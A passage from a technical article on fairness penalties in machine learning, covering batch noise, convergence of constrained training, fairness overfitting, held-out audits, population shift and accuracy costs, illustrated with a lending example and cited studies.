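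*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that a broad family of penalties is biased upward, as measured disparities are. Training on batches therefore minimises the log loss plus λ times the average batch disparity, which is not the objective the developer intended. That average is about 0.25 if the classifier approves half of both groups, 0.15 if it approves 90% of both, and zero if it approves everyone. On the full data, a plain penalty would be close to zero in all three cases. On small batches, it pushes the classifier towards approving nearly everyone or nearly no one.

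Batch noise can also reverse the direction of a step. If the true approval rates are 60% for the majority and 40% for the minority, the minority appears to have the higher rate in about three batches out of ten, and the penalty then pushes training to widen the real gap. The opposing pushes partly cancel, leaving the penalty with roughly 40% of the force it would have at the same λ on the full data.

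A penalty that accounts for uncertainty has a further problem, because its value depends on how many people are in the calculation. The last three columns of this table assume that the sample shows the true rates of 60% and 40%:

| Records used | Minority members | Expected gap if the model is fair | Uncertainty score | Lower-bound penalty | Upper-bound penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.77 |
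| 1,024 | 51 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 4,096 | 205 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

With a batch of 64 records, the lower-bound penalty ignores a gap that is clear in the full data. Collecting ten times as many records would not change the first row, because each batch would still have 64. The SAFER threshold from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* would be about 18 times too high if the program calculated it on a batch of this size.

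### Larger, balanced and remembered batches

The simplest remedy is a larger batch. *fairret* (2023), the paper behind the FAIRRET penalties, calculated a penalty for one unfair classifier on batches of different sizes. With batches of about 1,024 records or more, the average penalty closely matched the value for all 39,133 test records. On very small batches, the penalty was mostly meaningless because some groups were missing. The paper's experiments use batches of 4,096.

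Batches of that size often don't fit in memory when the model is large. Programmers commonly add up the gradients from several small batches before taking a step, but this doesn't remove the bias if they calculate the gap separately for each small batch.

A stratified batch contains a fixed number of people from each group. With 32 from each, the expected gap for a fair model that approves half of each group falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The program must then weight each minority record by 0.1 and each majority record by 1.9 in the log loss, or it will train the model for a population that is half minority. Stratified sampling also uses each minority record about 19 times for every pass through the majority. In *FairBatch* (2020), an outer procedure adjusts the mix of groups during training to make the model fairer, while ordinary gradient descent trains the model on the resulting batches.

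The program can also use the full data only where it needs them. A penalty on approval rates has the gradient

(∂penalty/∂r₁ × gradient of r₁) + (∂penalty/∂r₂ × gradient of r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' approval rates. The two multipliers need accurate rates and group sizes, so the program can calculate them on the whole training set every few hundred steps and hold them fixed in between. The gradient of each rate is an average over the group's members, which a batch can estimate without bias. The standard error then describes the dataset, whatever the batch size. The drawback is that the multipliers go out of date as the model changes.

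A running average updates the rates after each batch. If the program mixes 1% of the new batch's rate with 99% of the old average, the result is about as precise as a sample of 200 batches, or about 600 minority members. However, the rates from some of those batches were computed with an earlier version of the model.

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, developed a method called FERMI that uses a related idea and has a convergence guarantee. Its penalty measures how strongly decisions depend on group membership:

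Σ P(y, s)² / [P(y) P(s)] − 1

Here y is the decision and s is the group. A batch gives a biased estimate of this sum because it contains squares and ratios. FERMI rewrites the sum as the largest value of a simpler expression that adds up one term per person. The same trick works for the square of a signed gap g:

g² = the largest value of 2wg − w², over all numbers w

The maximum is at w = g. For any fixed w, the expression contains g but not its square, so the expression can be estimated from a batch without bias. The program alternates between updating the model to lower the expression and updating w to raise it. Each update to w moves it a little towards the latest batch's gap, so w becomes a running average of the batch gaps.

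Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges with any batch size, even one. On the Adult dataset, they compared it with three other methods at batch sizes from 1 to 64. FERMI had the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy at every size, and with batches of four it did almost as well as with the full data. With batches of one, none of the other methods beat a baseline that randomly replaced the model's answers with the more common answer. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which extends the approach, likewise found that most competing methods performed worse at batch sizes of 2 and 8.

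The guarantee is that training reaches a point where the slope of the objective is nearly zero, which may not be the best model. A larger λ requires more steps. FERMI penalises the dependence measured in the training data without accounting for whether chance could explain it, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a lower-bound or upper-bound penalty.

Batch size may matter less when groups are larger. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) varied it from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found only small effects on fairness. One measure of disparity tended to fall with larger batches on two datasets and to rise on two others.

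### Models that no weight can reach

Training with a series of penalty weights produces a series of models, from the most accurate to the most equal. On a graph with disparity along the bottom and log loss up the side, all models with the same total lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Minimizing the total means finding the lowest such line that still touches an achievable model. Training can therefore never select a point above a straight line between two other models. This is why it could not select the lender's Model 3, which had a log loss of 0.425 at a disparity of 0.10, where the line between Models 1 and 2 has a log loss of 0.42.

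Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which this rules out almost every model. The model has one parameter x between 0 and π/2 and a loss of cos x, and we take sin x as its disparity. With disparity limited to 0.6, the lowest possible loss is 0.8. The slope of the curve of loss against disparity at that point corresponds to λ = 0.75, which gives a total of 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25. But a model with no loss and a disparity of 1 has a total of only 0.75, so training produces that model instead. Any λ below 1 gives maximum disparity, and any λ above 1 gives no disparity but maximum loss.

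The lender could fill the gap in its own curve by choosing between models at random. If both models favour the same group, using Model 1 for a third of applicants and Model 2 for the rest would give an expected disparity of 0.10 and a log loss of 0.42, slightly better than Model 3. The drawback is that two identical applicants could get different answers.

Agarwal and co-authors' 2018 reduction builds such a mixture automatically. It trains an ordinary classifier on reweighted records, raises the weight on any fairness limit that the classifier violates, and trains again. The final model chooses at random among the classifiers. According to Lowy and colleagues, the method is guaranteed to converge, but not when training on small batches.

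### Letting training set the weight

The Lagrangian method updates λ after each step with a simple rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (disparity − limit))

The step size η sets how fast λ responds. Ramirez and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method on a small classification task from Cotter and co-authors, requiring the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They first tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the same 20 values as step sizes, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times. Its accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target, and each run took about 5% longer. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but such a search takes more training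 runs.

Batch noise can make the rule raise λ even when the classifier is fair. Suppose the lender sets a limit of 0.10 and calculates the disparity on batches of 64. A perfectly fair classifier that approves half of each group has an average batch gap of 0.25, so λ rises by 0.15η per step on average until the classifier gives nearly everyone the same answer. An upper-bound penalty makes this worse, because it adds a large margin to a gap that is already too large. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight that never stops growing often means that the model cannot meet the limit, but here the cause would be the small batches. The program should therefore update λ from the full training set or a good running average.

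Soft counts also cause error, since the surrogate disparity may meet the limit when the real one doesn't. Cotter et al. address this by treating training as a two-player game. One player adjusts the model using a smooth surrogate, and the other adjusts the penalty weights using the actual yes/no decisions, so the weight keeps rising as long as those decisions break the limit.

These methods are less established than ordinary training. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent algorithms for training neural networks on random batches under fairness limits and found none with a convergence guarantee for the general case.

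### How strong is too strong?

The same λ affects members of small groups more than members of large ones. Suppose the penalty compares the groups' average scores, and a borrower who did not repay has a score of 0.5. Raising that score increases the log loss at a rate of 2/N, where N is the number of records. If the borrower belongs to the group with the lower average, it also reduces the penalty at a rate of λ/n, where n is the group's size. The reduction is larger than the increase if λ is greater than 2n/N. This threshold is 1 for a group with half of the records but only 0.1 for a group with 5% of them. A moderate λ can therefore outweigh the evidence about individual minority borrowers.

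Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, report a case in which a high penalty weight ruined a model that predicts links in a network. They measured disparity as the difference in average predicted probability between same-group and different-group pairs, and performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a real link above a false one (guessing gives 0.5). On one dataset, making the groups' average internal representations equal reduced the disparity from 0.031 to 0.003, while AUC fell only from 0.908 to 0.897. They then tried to remove the remaining disparity by penalising variation within each group. The disparity reached zero only at weights so high that AUC collapsed, because the penalty pulled all the representations towards a single point.

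The convergence proof covers only penalty weights below γ × n/2, where n is the size of the smallest group and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. The penalty divides by group size, so it has a stronger effect on each member of a small group.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) chooses the penalty weight λ after tuning the model's other settings without a penalty. It trains the model with a range of weights, compares the results on a validation set, and retrains with the chosen weight on all the data except the test set.

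They suggest dividing the unpenalised model's loss by its penalty to get a starting point for the range. For the lender's Model 1, this gives 0.40/0.20 = 2. Since Model 2 beats Model 1 at any weight above 0.2, the lender should also search well below 2.

To compare weights, Lee and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each group's whole distribution of predictions is from the overall distribution. It can reveal distortions from an excessive weight even when the penalty looks small. They also track accuracy to rule out models that ignore their inputs. They advise against choosing λ by a p-value because even a trivial dependence is statistically significant in a large dataset, so a developer trying to eliminate significance would keep raising λ.

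A lower-bound penalty avoids that problem because it measures the size of the established gap, but its scale changes with the amount of data. The lender's statistical parity gap of 0.20 gives a lower-bound penalty of 0.03 with 150 applicants and would give one of 0.15 with 1,500 at the same approval rates. With the same λ, the penalty term would then be more than four times as large, so the lender would have to choose λ again whenever the dataset grew substantially.

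### One training run is weak evidence

*Fairness Uncertainty Quantification* (Roy and Mohapatra, 2023) trained a linear classifier 200 times on artificial data with a limit on unfairness. Every run used the same test data and starting parameters, so the differences came from the random stream of training records. The average disparity was 0.025, but one run in 40 had a disparity of at least 0.042 (the 97.5% quantile). The paper also developed a way to estimate this spread from a single pass through the data, although its theory covers only linear classifiers with well-behaved losses.

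If we treat those results as roughly normal, the standard deviation σ between runs is about 0.009. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so it must exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, to stand out from this variation. That threshold is 0.024 here, nearly as large as the average disparity. Ginjala and colleagues apply the same rule to their speech recognition models. Their ethnicity gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, with the result divided by the overall rate. The gaps from two runs must differ by more than 0.30 to meet the rule.

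Their experiments show why ordinary checks can miss the problem, though they don't involve a fairness penalty. The error rates of six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on speech similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. With dropout turned off, 78% of the variation in the ethnicity gap remained, which suggests that the order of the training records was the main cause. Training for three passes instead of one did not reduce the variation.

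A stronger penalty can also make a model's accuracy less predictable. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) repeated its experiments on two small datasets for predicting the time until an event, using five seeds that also changed which records were in the test set. A higher penalty weight consistently improved the average fairness score, but on one dataset it made the predictions worse on average and more variable.

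Trying several weights and reporting only the best result adds another error. Suppose a developer tries five weights that have no effect, and the resulting disparities have the same mean and spread as in Roy and Mohapatra's experiment. The lowest of the five would average about 0.015, which looks like a 40% improvement over the mean of 0.025.

For a convincing test, a developer fixes the penalty weight in advance and trains models with and without the penalty on the same seeds and data splits. If the runs are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction d at the 5% significance level requires about 15.7 × (σ/d)² runs of each version. For a reduction of 0.01 with σ = 0.009, that is about 13 runs of each.

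## Does fairness reached in training hold for new people?

A penalty narrows the disparity among the people in the training set, but the lender's decisions affect people outside it. If the disparity is larger for new people than for the training set, the model has overfitted the fairness penalty, much as it can overfit the prediction loss.

### How a model overfits a fairness penalty

The lender's classifier approves 54 of the 72 group A applicants who would repay and 18 of the 30 in group B, a gap of 0.15. Approving four more of those 30 would raise group B's rate to 22/30 and cut the gap to 0.02. A simple classifier can do this only by changing how it treats something the four have in common, such as a short credit history. New applicants with short credit histories then benefit too. A large neural network can instead learn the combinations of income, age and postcode that identify those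 four people. It raises their scores and leaves almost everyone else's unchanged, so among new applicants who would repay, group B's approval rate stays near 0.60 and the gap near 0.15.

In the extreme case, a network fits its training labels perfectly. It approves every applicant who repaid, 72 in group A and 30 in group B, and rejects everyone who did not. The equal opportunity disparity is then zero even without a penalty, so a penalty on it has nothing to correct. Accounting for uncertainty doesn't help, because the estimated standard error is also zero, which makes the lower-bound and upper-bound penalties zero. The utility penalty is 0.005, close to its value when fairness is certain. The statistical parity gap is still 0.12, because 72% of group A repaid and 60% of group B did. A penalty on that gap has a slope, but the network can reduce the gap only by getting some training labels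 wrong.

### Measuring the overfitting

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness overfitting as the expected disparity on a new sample minus the disparity on the training sample, averaged over many possible training samples. Disparities measured on small samples are biased upward, but the two samples in the paper's experiments are the same size, so the bias affects both and largely cancels.

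One study trained neural networks on COMPAS samples of different sizes, with sex as the protected attribute. One network had no penalty. The others had the prejudice remover, a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions, or a penalty on a more general measure of statistical dependence. All four overfitted, especially on small samples. Some penalties reduced the overfitting slightly, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

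A penalty can double overfitting and still make a model fairer to new people. Suppose an unpenalised model has a disparity of 0.15 in training and 0.17 on new people, and a penalised one has 0.01 and 0.05. The gap doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but the penalised model is still much fairer. The danger is that a developer will expect the training disparity of 0.01 to hold for new people.

Laakom and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the overfitting for statistical parity. If we treat the group sizes as fixed, its simplest form is

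overfitting ≤ √(n × I/2) × [1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)]

Here n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, n is their total, and I is the mutual information between the trained model and its training records. The 2s come from the paper's definition of a group's rate, which adds 2 to each group size to avoid division by zero. The proof starts from the bracket, which limits how much the disparity can change when one training record is replaced, and therefore how much it can vary from sample to sample. The mutual information then limits how far training can fit the model to this variation, because a model that retains little about particular records cannot fit them individually.

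For 1,000 people, the bracket depends heavily on how they divide between the groups:

| Group sizes | Bracket | Limit if I = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.011 | 0.24 |
| 950 and 50 | 0.020 | 0.45 |
| 990 and 10 | 0.084 | 1.89 |

Adding 50 people to the smaller group in the third row would almost halve the bracket, while adding them to the larger group would hardly change it. The last limit is useless because a disparity cannot exceed 1. An I of 1 is only about 1.4 bits, and a neural network can retain far more than that about its training data, so this form of the limit is often too loose to use. A tighter version in the paper depends on how much the model's fairness losses reveal about which records it trained on, and it closely followed the measured overfitting on COMPAS.

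Equalised odds compares the groups' approval rates separately among people who qualify and people who don't, so the limit depends on the combination of group and outcome with the fewest people. In the lender's records, that is the 20 group B borrowers who did not repay.

The bracket is smallest when the groups are the same size, so the researchers tried drawing half of every training batch from each sex. With 2,500 COMPAS records, this cut the test disparity from 0.026 to 0.003 for the penalty on average predictions, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for the prejudice remover. The paper attributes the improvement to reduced overfitting, but balanced batches also give a more accurate estimate of the disparity during training. The second explanation fits the results better, because balancing helped the penalty on average predictions much less with only 250 records, where overfitting is worst, reducing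 its disparity from 0.056 to 0.042.

### Earlier evidence from deep networks

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, had already reported that fairness penalties can fail in large networks. They trained a network to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its AUC, or ranking accuracy, for men and women. These are the average gaps between the sexes:

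| Penalty | Training | Validation (about 45,000 images) | Test (234 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact, a ratio form of statistical parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss for men and women | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The network trained without a penalty already looked fair on its training images because it had fitted them so well. On the test images, the gaps between groups were larger with two of the penalties than with none. The equal-loss penalty was the exception, but for the condition where it narrowed the sex gap most, the differences between age groups grew.

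The X-ray test set has only 234 images, too few to show that the penalties made the model less fair, because chance alone could produce gaps of several hundredths. On the much larger validation set, all four models had gaps of about 0.01 or less. The X-ray results are therefore better evidence that the penalties achieved little than that they did harm.

The evidence from face recognition is stronger. Cherepanova and her co-authors changed the training to separate women's faces from one another more clearly, because the original model recognised women less accurately than men. On new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On 1,000 people outside the training set, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. Testing only on new photographs of people from the training set would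 have missed this increase.

### Separate data for the penalty weight

If fairness measured on the training data is misleading, a developer could calculate the penalty on other data. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this on the X-rays, but the test gaps were 0.054 to 0.091, still larger than the 0.047 without a penalty. The network could overfit the second dataset too, because the penalty's gradient adjusted all the network's parameters.

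Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, treat training as a game between two players. One player adjusts the model using the training data. The other uses separate validation data only to adjust the penalty weights, one for each fairness limit. Because there are only a few weights, adjusting them leaves little room to fit the individuals in the validation data. For two versions of the method, they prove an upper bound on the difference between violations on validation data and on new people. The bound depends on the size of the validation set and the number of fairness limits, but not on the complexity of the model.

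The experiments compared a simpler version, without that guarantee, with training on all the data at once, averaging the results over 100 random splits. A violation is the amount by which a model exceeds the strictest of its fairness limits, so a negative value means it meets all of them.

| Dataset | Test violation: no limits | One dataset | Two datasets | Test error: one dataset | Two datasets |
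|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business records | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Separate data clearly helped on three of the four datasets. On COMPAS, the ordinary one-dataset method met every limit in training but removed hardly any of the violation on new people, while the two-dataset method removed almost all of it. The two-dataset method had a higher error rate, at least partly because its model learned from only half the records. On the other three datasets, most of the improvement carried over to new people even with the ordinary method. Fairness overfitting therefore varies a great deal, and a developer can't assume in advance whether fairness will carry over.

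### Intervals calculated on training data

A penalty that accounts for uncertainty usually relies on standard errors calculated from the same records used to train the model. The formulas for these errors assume that the model was fixed before the data were drawn, but training selects the model partly because its disparity on those records is small.

Suppose training has equalised two groups' approval rates at 50%. The 95% interval for the gap then runs from −0.14 to 0.14 with 100 people in each group and from −0.04 to 0.04 with 1,000, whatever the gap is among new people. If a large network has reached equality by fitting individuals in the training data and the gap among new people is 0.15, neither interval contains it, and using larger groups only narrows the interval around zero.

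Bayesian versions have the same problem. Duong and Conrad's uncertainty score uses a Beta distribution, which assumes each approval is evidence about an unknown rate, but during training the model has been adjusted to produce those approvals. The score is therefore meaningful only for a finished decision-maker judged on new cases.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) distinguishes the fairness of a model's output from the reliability of a fairness measurement. A measurement on training data is reliable only if the model adapts little to the sample and no group is a vanishingly small share of the population. Keeping information about people's group membership out of the model is not enough, because the model can still overfit their other characteristics.

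Standard errors from training data can still help set how strongly to penalize each gap, as in SAFER's gate, but they cannot show that the finished model is fair. In the simulation with known gaps, a larger share of the improvement for the smallest groups carried over to test data with SAFER than with the plain penalty. A penalty that stops acting on a gap once it is within the noise may make a model less likely to fit individuals.

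### What a held-out audit restores, and what it costs

A held-out audit measures the disparity on people whose records were not used in training. Because the model is fixed before the audit, the usual confidence intervals are valid again. In simulations with independent training and evaluation data, *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) found that these intervals contained the fitted model's true disparity about as often as they should. The intervals apply only to that model, so a retrained model would need a new audit.

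Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, keep audit records out of every decision about whether to update a model. If a lender changes its penalty weight because of a disappointing audit, those records have influenced the model and can't provide an independent test of the next version. For the same reason, a Seldonian algorithm tests only one candidate on its safety data.

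The cost falls mainly on small groups. The lender has 30 group B applicants who repaid, and every one it saves for the audit is one fewer to learn from. This table shows the margin of error for the equal opportunity gap if the approval rates stay at 75% and 60%:

| Share held out | Group B left for training | Group B in the audit | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 6 | ±0.45 |
| 30% | 21 | 9 | ±0.37 |
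| 50% | 15 | 15 | ±0.29 |

Even half the data would not be enough to distinguish a gap of 0.15 from equal treatment. For a margin of ±0.05, the audit would need at least 369 group B applicants who repaid, even if the lender knew group A's rate exactly. If the lender also used Cotter and colleagues' method, it would have to divide the 30 people three ways.

Cross-validation lets the lender use everyone's data for both training and auditing. The lender trains several models, leaving a different part of the data out of each, and audits each model on the part left out. But the result applies to the training procedure, not the particular model the lender will use, and the usual confidence intervals are only approximate because the models share most of their training data.

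Small samples tend to make disparities look larger than they are, even in held-out audits, so an audit can understate a penalty's benefit. In an example by Ceross and Zhu, one model treats two groups equally and another has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, chance would add about 2 points to the fair model's measured gap and almost nothing to the other's, so the measured gaps would differ by only 3.05 points on average.

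### When the population changes

A held-out audit tests fairness for people like those in its sample. Applicants may change after deployment, and some fairness criteria are less affected by this than others. If only the groups' shares of the population change, each group's approval rate stays the same, and so does the disparity between them. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that the overall approval rate then changes by the disparity times the change in one group's share.

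Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a change in how many people qualify within each group. They assume that qualified applicants still look like the qualified applicants of the past, and likewise for unqualified ones. A group's approval rate is then

q × (approval rate if qualified) + (1 − q) × (approval rate if unqualified)

where q is the share who qualify. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, and 60% of each group qualify. Both approval rates are 56%. If a local recession lowers group B's share to 40%, its approval rate falls to 44%. Statistical parity now fails by 0.12, although equal opportunity still holds exactly. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier cannot keep statistical parity through such a change unless the changes in the two groups happen to offset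 each other.

Real changes rarely satisfy that assumption. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Some of the training methods aimed to make the models fairer, though none penalised a disparity directly. The models that were most accurate in Boston were generally the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Among 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in another three. In the five negative cases, choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to give other hospitals a less fair one.

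They also tested one unpenalised model on a California dataset and then on the Boston one. In California, it labelled ill patients as healthy at nearly the same rate for women and men. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men. The rate rose for both sexes, but the increase was about five times as large for women.

Fairness can also change over time within one health system. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on surgeries performed at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia, then tracked the models' performance until 2023. The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Updating the models to keep them accurate overall brought the gap back to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia.

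Checking whether an update has helped is difficult. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits that tested whether updating had changed the gap in true positive rates by more than half a percentage point. Each audit covered ten periods, with 1,250 people per period. With a standard bootstrap interval, 78 audits were correct, 3 were wrong, and 1,919 were inconclusive. Another method of computing the interval from the same data increased the correct conclusions to 376 and the wrong ones to 43. Of those 43 wrong conclusions, 13 were that updating had reduced the gap when it had not.

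## What does a fairness penalty cost in accuracy, and who bears the cost?

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan. A perfect classifier approves exactly those people, so its disparity in approval rates is 0.20. To remove that disparity, the lender has to make some wrong decisions deliberately. If it approves 40% of each group, it has to reject 10% of group A, all of whom would have repaid, and approve 10% of group B, none of whom will repay. Its overall error rate is then 10%. Any shared approval rate between 30% and 50% gives the same error rate, and any rate outside that range gives a higher one.

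Equal opportunity doesn't reduce the accuracy of a perfect classifier, which approves everyone who would repay in both groups. Real classifiers make mistakes, so an equal opportunity penalty usually reduces their accuracy too, especially when the data predict repayment better for one group than for the other. Better predictions can eliminate this loss, unlike the loss from statistical parity.

### The general bound

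The share of a group that truly qualifies is its base rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for any classifier

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ gap in base rates − disparity

where the disparity is the gap in approval rates. The proof is short. If 50% of a group qualify and a classifier approves 40%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Each group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its approval rate and its base rate, and if the approval rates are closer together than the base rates, those distances have to make up the difference. Under exact statistical parity, at least one group has an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more.

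The bound ignores the sizes of the groups, so a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If group B made up only 10% of applicants, the lender would do best to approve 50% of each group. Overall error would be 2%, but every mistake would be in group B, where one decision in five would be wrong.

Zhao and Gordon also trained neural networks on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Their penalty grows when a second model can predict a person's sex from the network's internal representation. The error rates below for men and women follow from the sums and differences they report.

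| Penalty weight | Disparity | Overall error | Error for men | Error for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Removing five sixths of the disparity lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Increasing the penalty's weight tenfold then lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but barely reduced the disparity further. Error rates rose for both sexes, and at a weight of 5 they had risen more for women than for men.

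### Why the first reductions are cheap

The most accurate way to meet a limit on disparity is to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying as well as possible and then use a different threshold for each group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use this result to estimate the lowest error that any classifier could reach at a given disparity. For statistical parity, if the classifier favours group A, the thresholds are

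A: ½ + λ/(2πA)  B: ½ − λ/(2πB)

where πA and πB are the groups' shares of all applicants.

These thresholds change the decisions on borderline applicants first, and those changes reduce accuracy only slightly. Rejecting someone with a 0.52 probability of repaying adds only 0.04 expected errors, because approving them would have been wrong 48% of the time. Rejecting someone with a 0.90 probability adds 0.80.

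Suppose the groups are the same size, the disparity is 0.20, and 1% of each group falls in every hundredth of the score scale.

| Remaining disparity | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 points |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 point |

The accuracy loss grows with the square of the gap that the lender closes, so closing the second half of the gap loses three times as much accuracy as closing the first. The perfect classifier lost 10 points of accuracy for the same reduction in the gap because it has no borderline applicants. A small loss can therefore mean that the model was already unsure about many people.

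Group size determines whose decisions change. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, its threshold moves to 0.31 and group A's moves to 0.51, a shift 19 times as large for group B. Error rises by 0.19 percentage points overall but by 3.6 percentage points within group B.

*Fairness through Aleatoric Uncertainty* applies a similar idea to training. Its loss prioritizes fairness for people whose outcomes are ambiguous and accuracy for everyone else. The paper reports a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than competing methods on tabular and image data. Its method uses uncertainty about individual outcomes, whereas a penalty such as SAFER responds to uncertainty about the gap between groups.

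An ordinary penalty often can't reach the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the finished model doesn't use the protected attribute and has to treat similar applicants from both groups alike. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), adjusting the decision rule of an ordinary logistic regression after training gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness on the Adult dataset than a method that optimized for both during training. So part of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to fairness comes from the particular method used.

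### What studies have measured

Berk and colleagues introduced a measure that they called the price of fairness:

price(α) = lowest error with unfairness at most α × the original / original error

A price of 1 means that fairness does not increase the error. If the lender's Model 2 is the best model with a quarter of Model 1's disparity, the price at α = 0.25 is 0.43/0.40, or 1.075. This example uses log loss as the error, whereas Berk and his co-authors used squared error. Among their six datasets, the price stayed low for COMPAS and for a set of prison sentences, but rose steadily for the Communities and Crime data and for law students. The price was usually higher for fairness between individuals than for fairness between groups. Allowing a separate model for each group helped surprisingly little, partly because separate models overfitted more.

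How much a fairness penalty reduces accuracy depends on the model's initial disparity. Halving the disparity counts as α = 0.5 whether it starts at 0.02 or 0.40, although the reduction from 0.40 affects far more people.

*Bias Begins with Data* by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), the broadest recent comparison, tested seven fairness methods in 136 scenarios, built from 44 datasets with various protected attributes. It covered 5,440 trained models, including unadjusted ones. In many cases, fairness and performance scores changed by 0.01 or less, so the methods had almost no effect. A small loss of accuracy in such a case is little evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. Where scores did change, better fairness usually came with worse performance. No method was consistently best, and results depended heavily on how well a person's other characteristics predicted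 the protected attribute.

Other recent studies differ in how large a cost they find:

- In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), fairness constraints changed accuracy by at most 0.06 on five datasets.
- In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), accuracy on four datasets was fairly stable at low and moderate penalty weights and dropped visibly at high ones.
- *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested large models that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for new ones. The two most accurate were also among the least fair, and a model trained with a fairness penalty became fairer but less accurate as the weight increased.

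A measured loss of accuracy can also come partly from optimising for a different goal. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations. The thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without the outcome, so any loss of ordinary accuracy was not due only to making the model fairer. The thresholds reduced the disparity between groups in only 9 of 14 cases where it started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of 4 where it started below 0.05. In the five high-disparity cases where they had failed, the thresholds did reduce the disparity when Narla either required a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data.

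The best-known evidence for negligible costs comes from public programmes. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or places:

| Setting | Places available | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach after jail, Kansas | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
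| Housing inspections, San José | Limited by staff | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | Over-age and other students |
| Classroom fundraising, United States | 1,000 | Richer and poorer schools |

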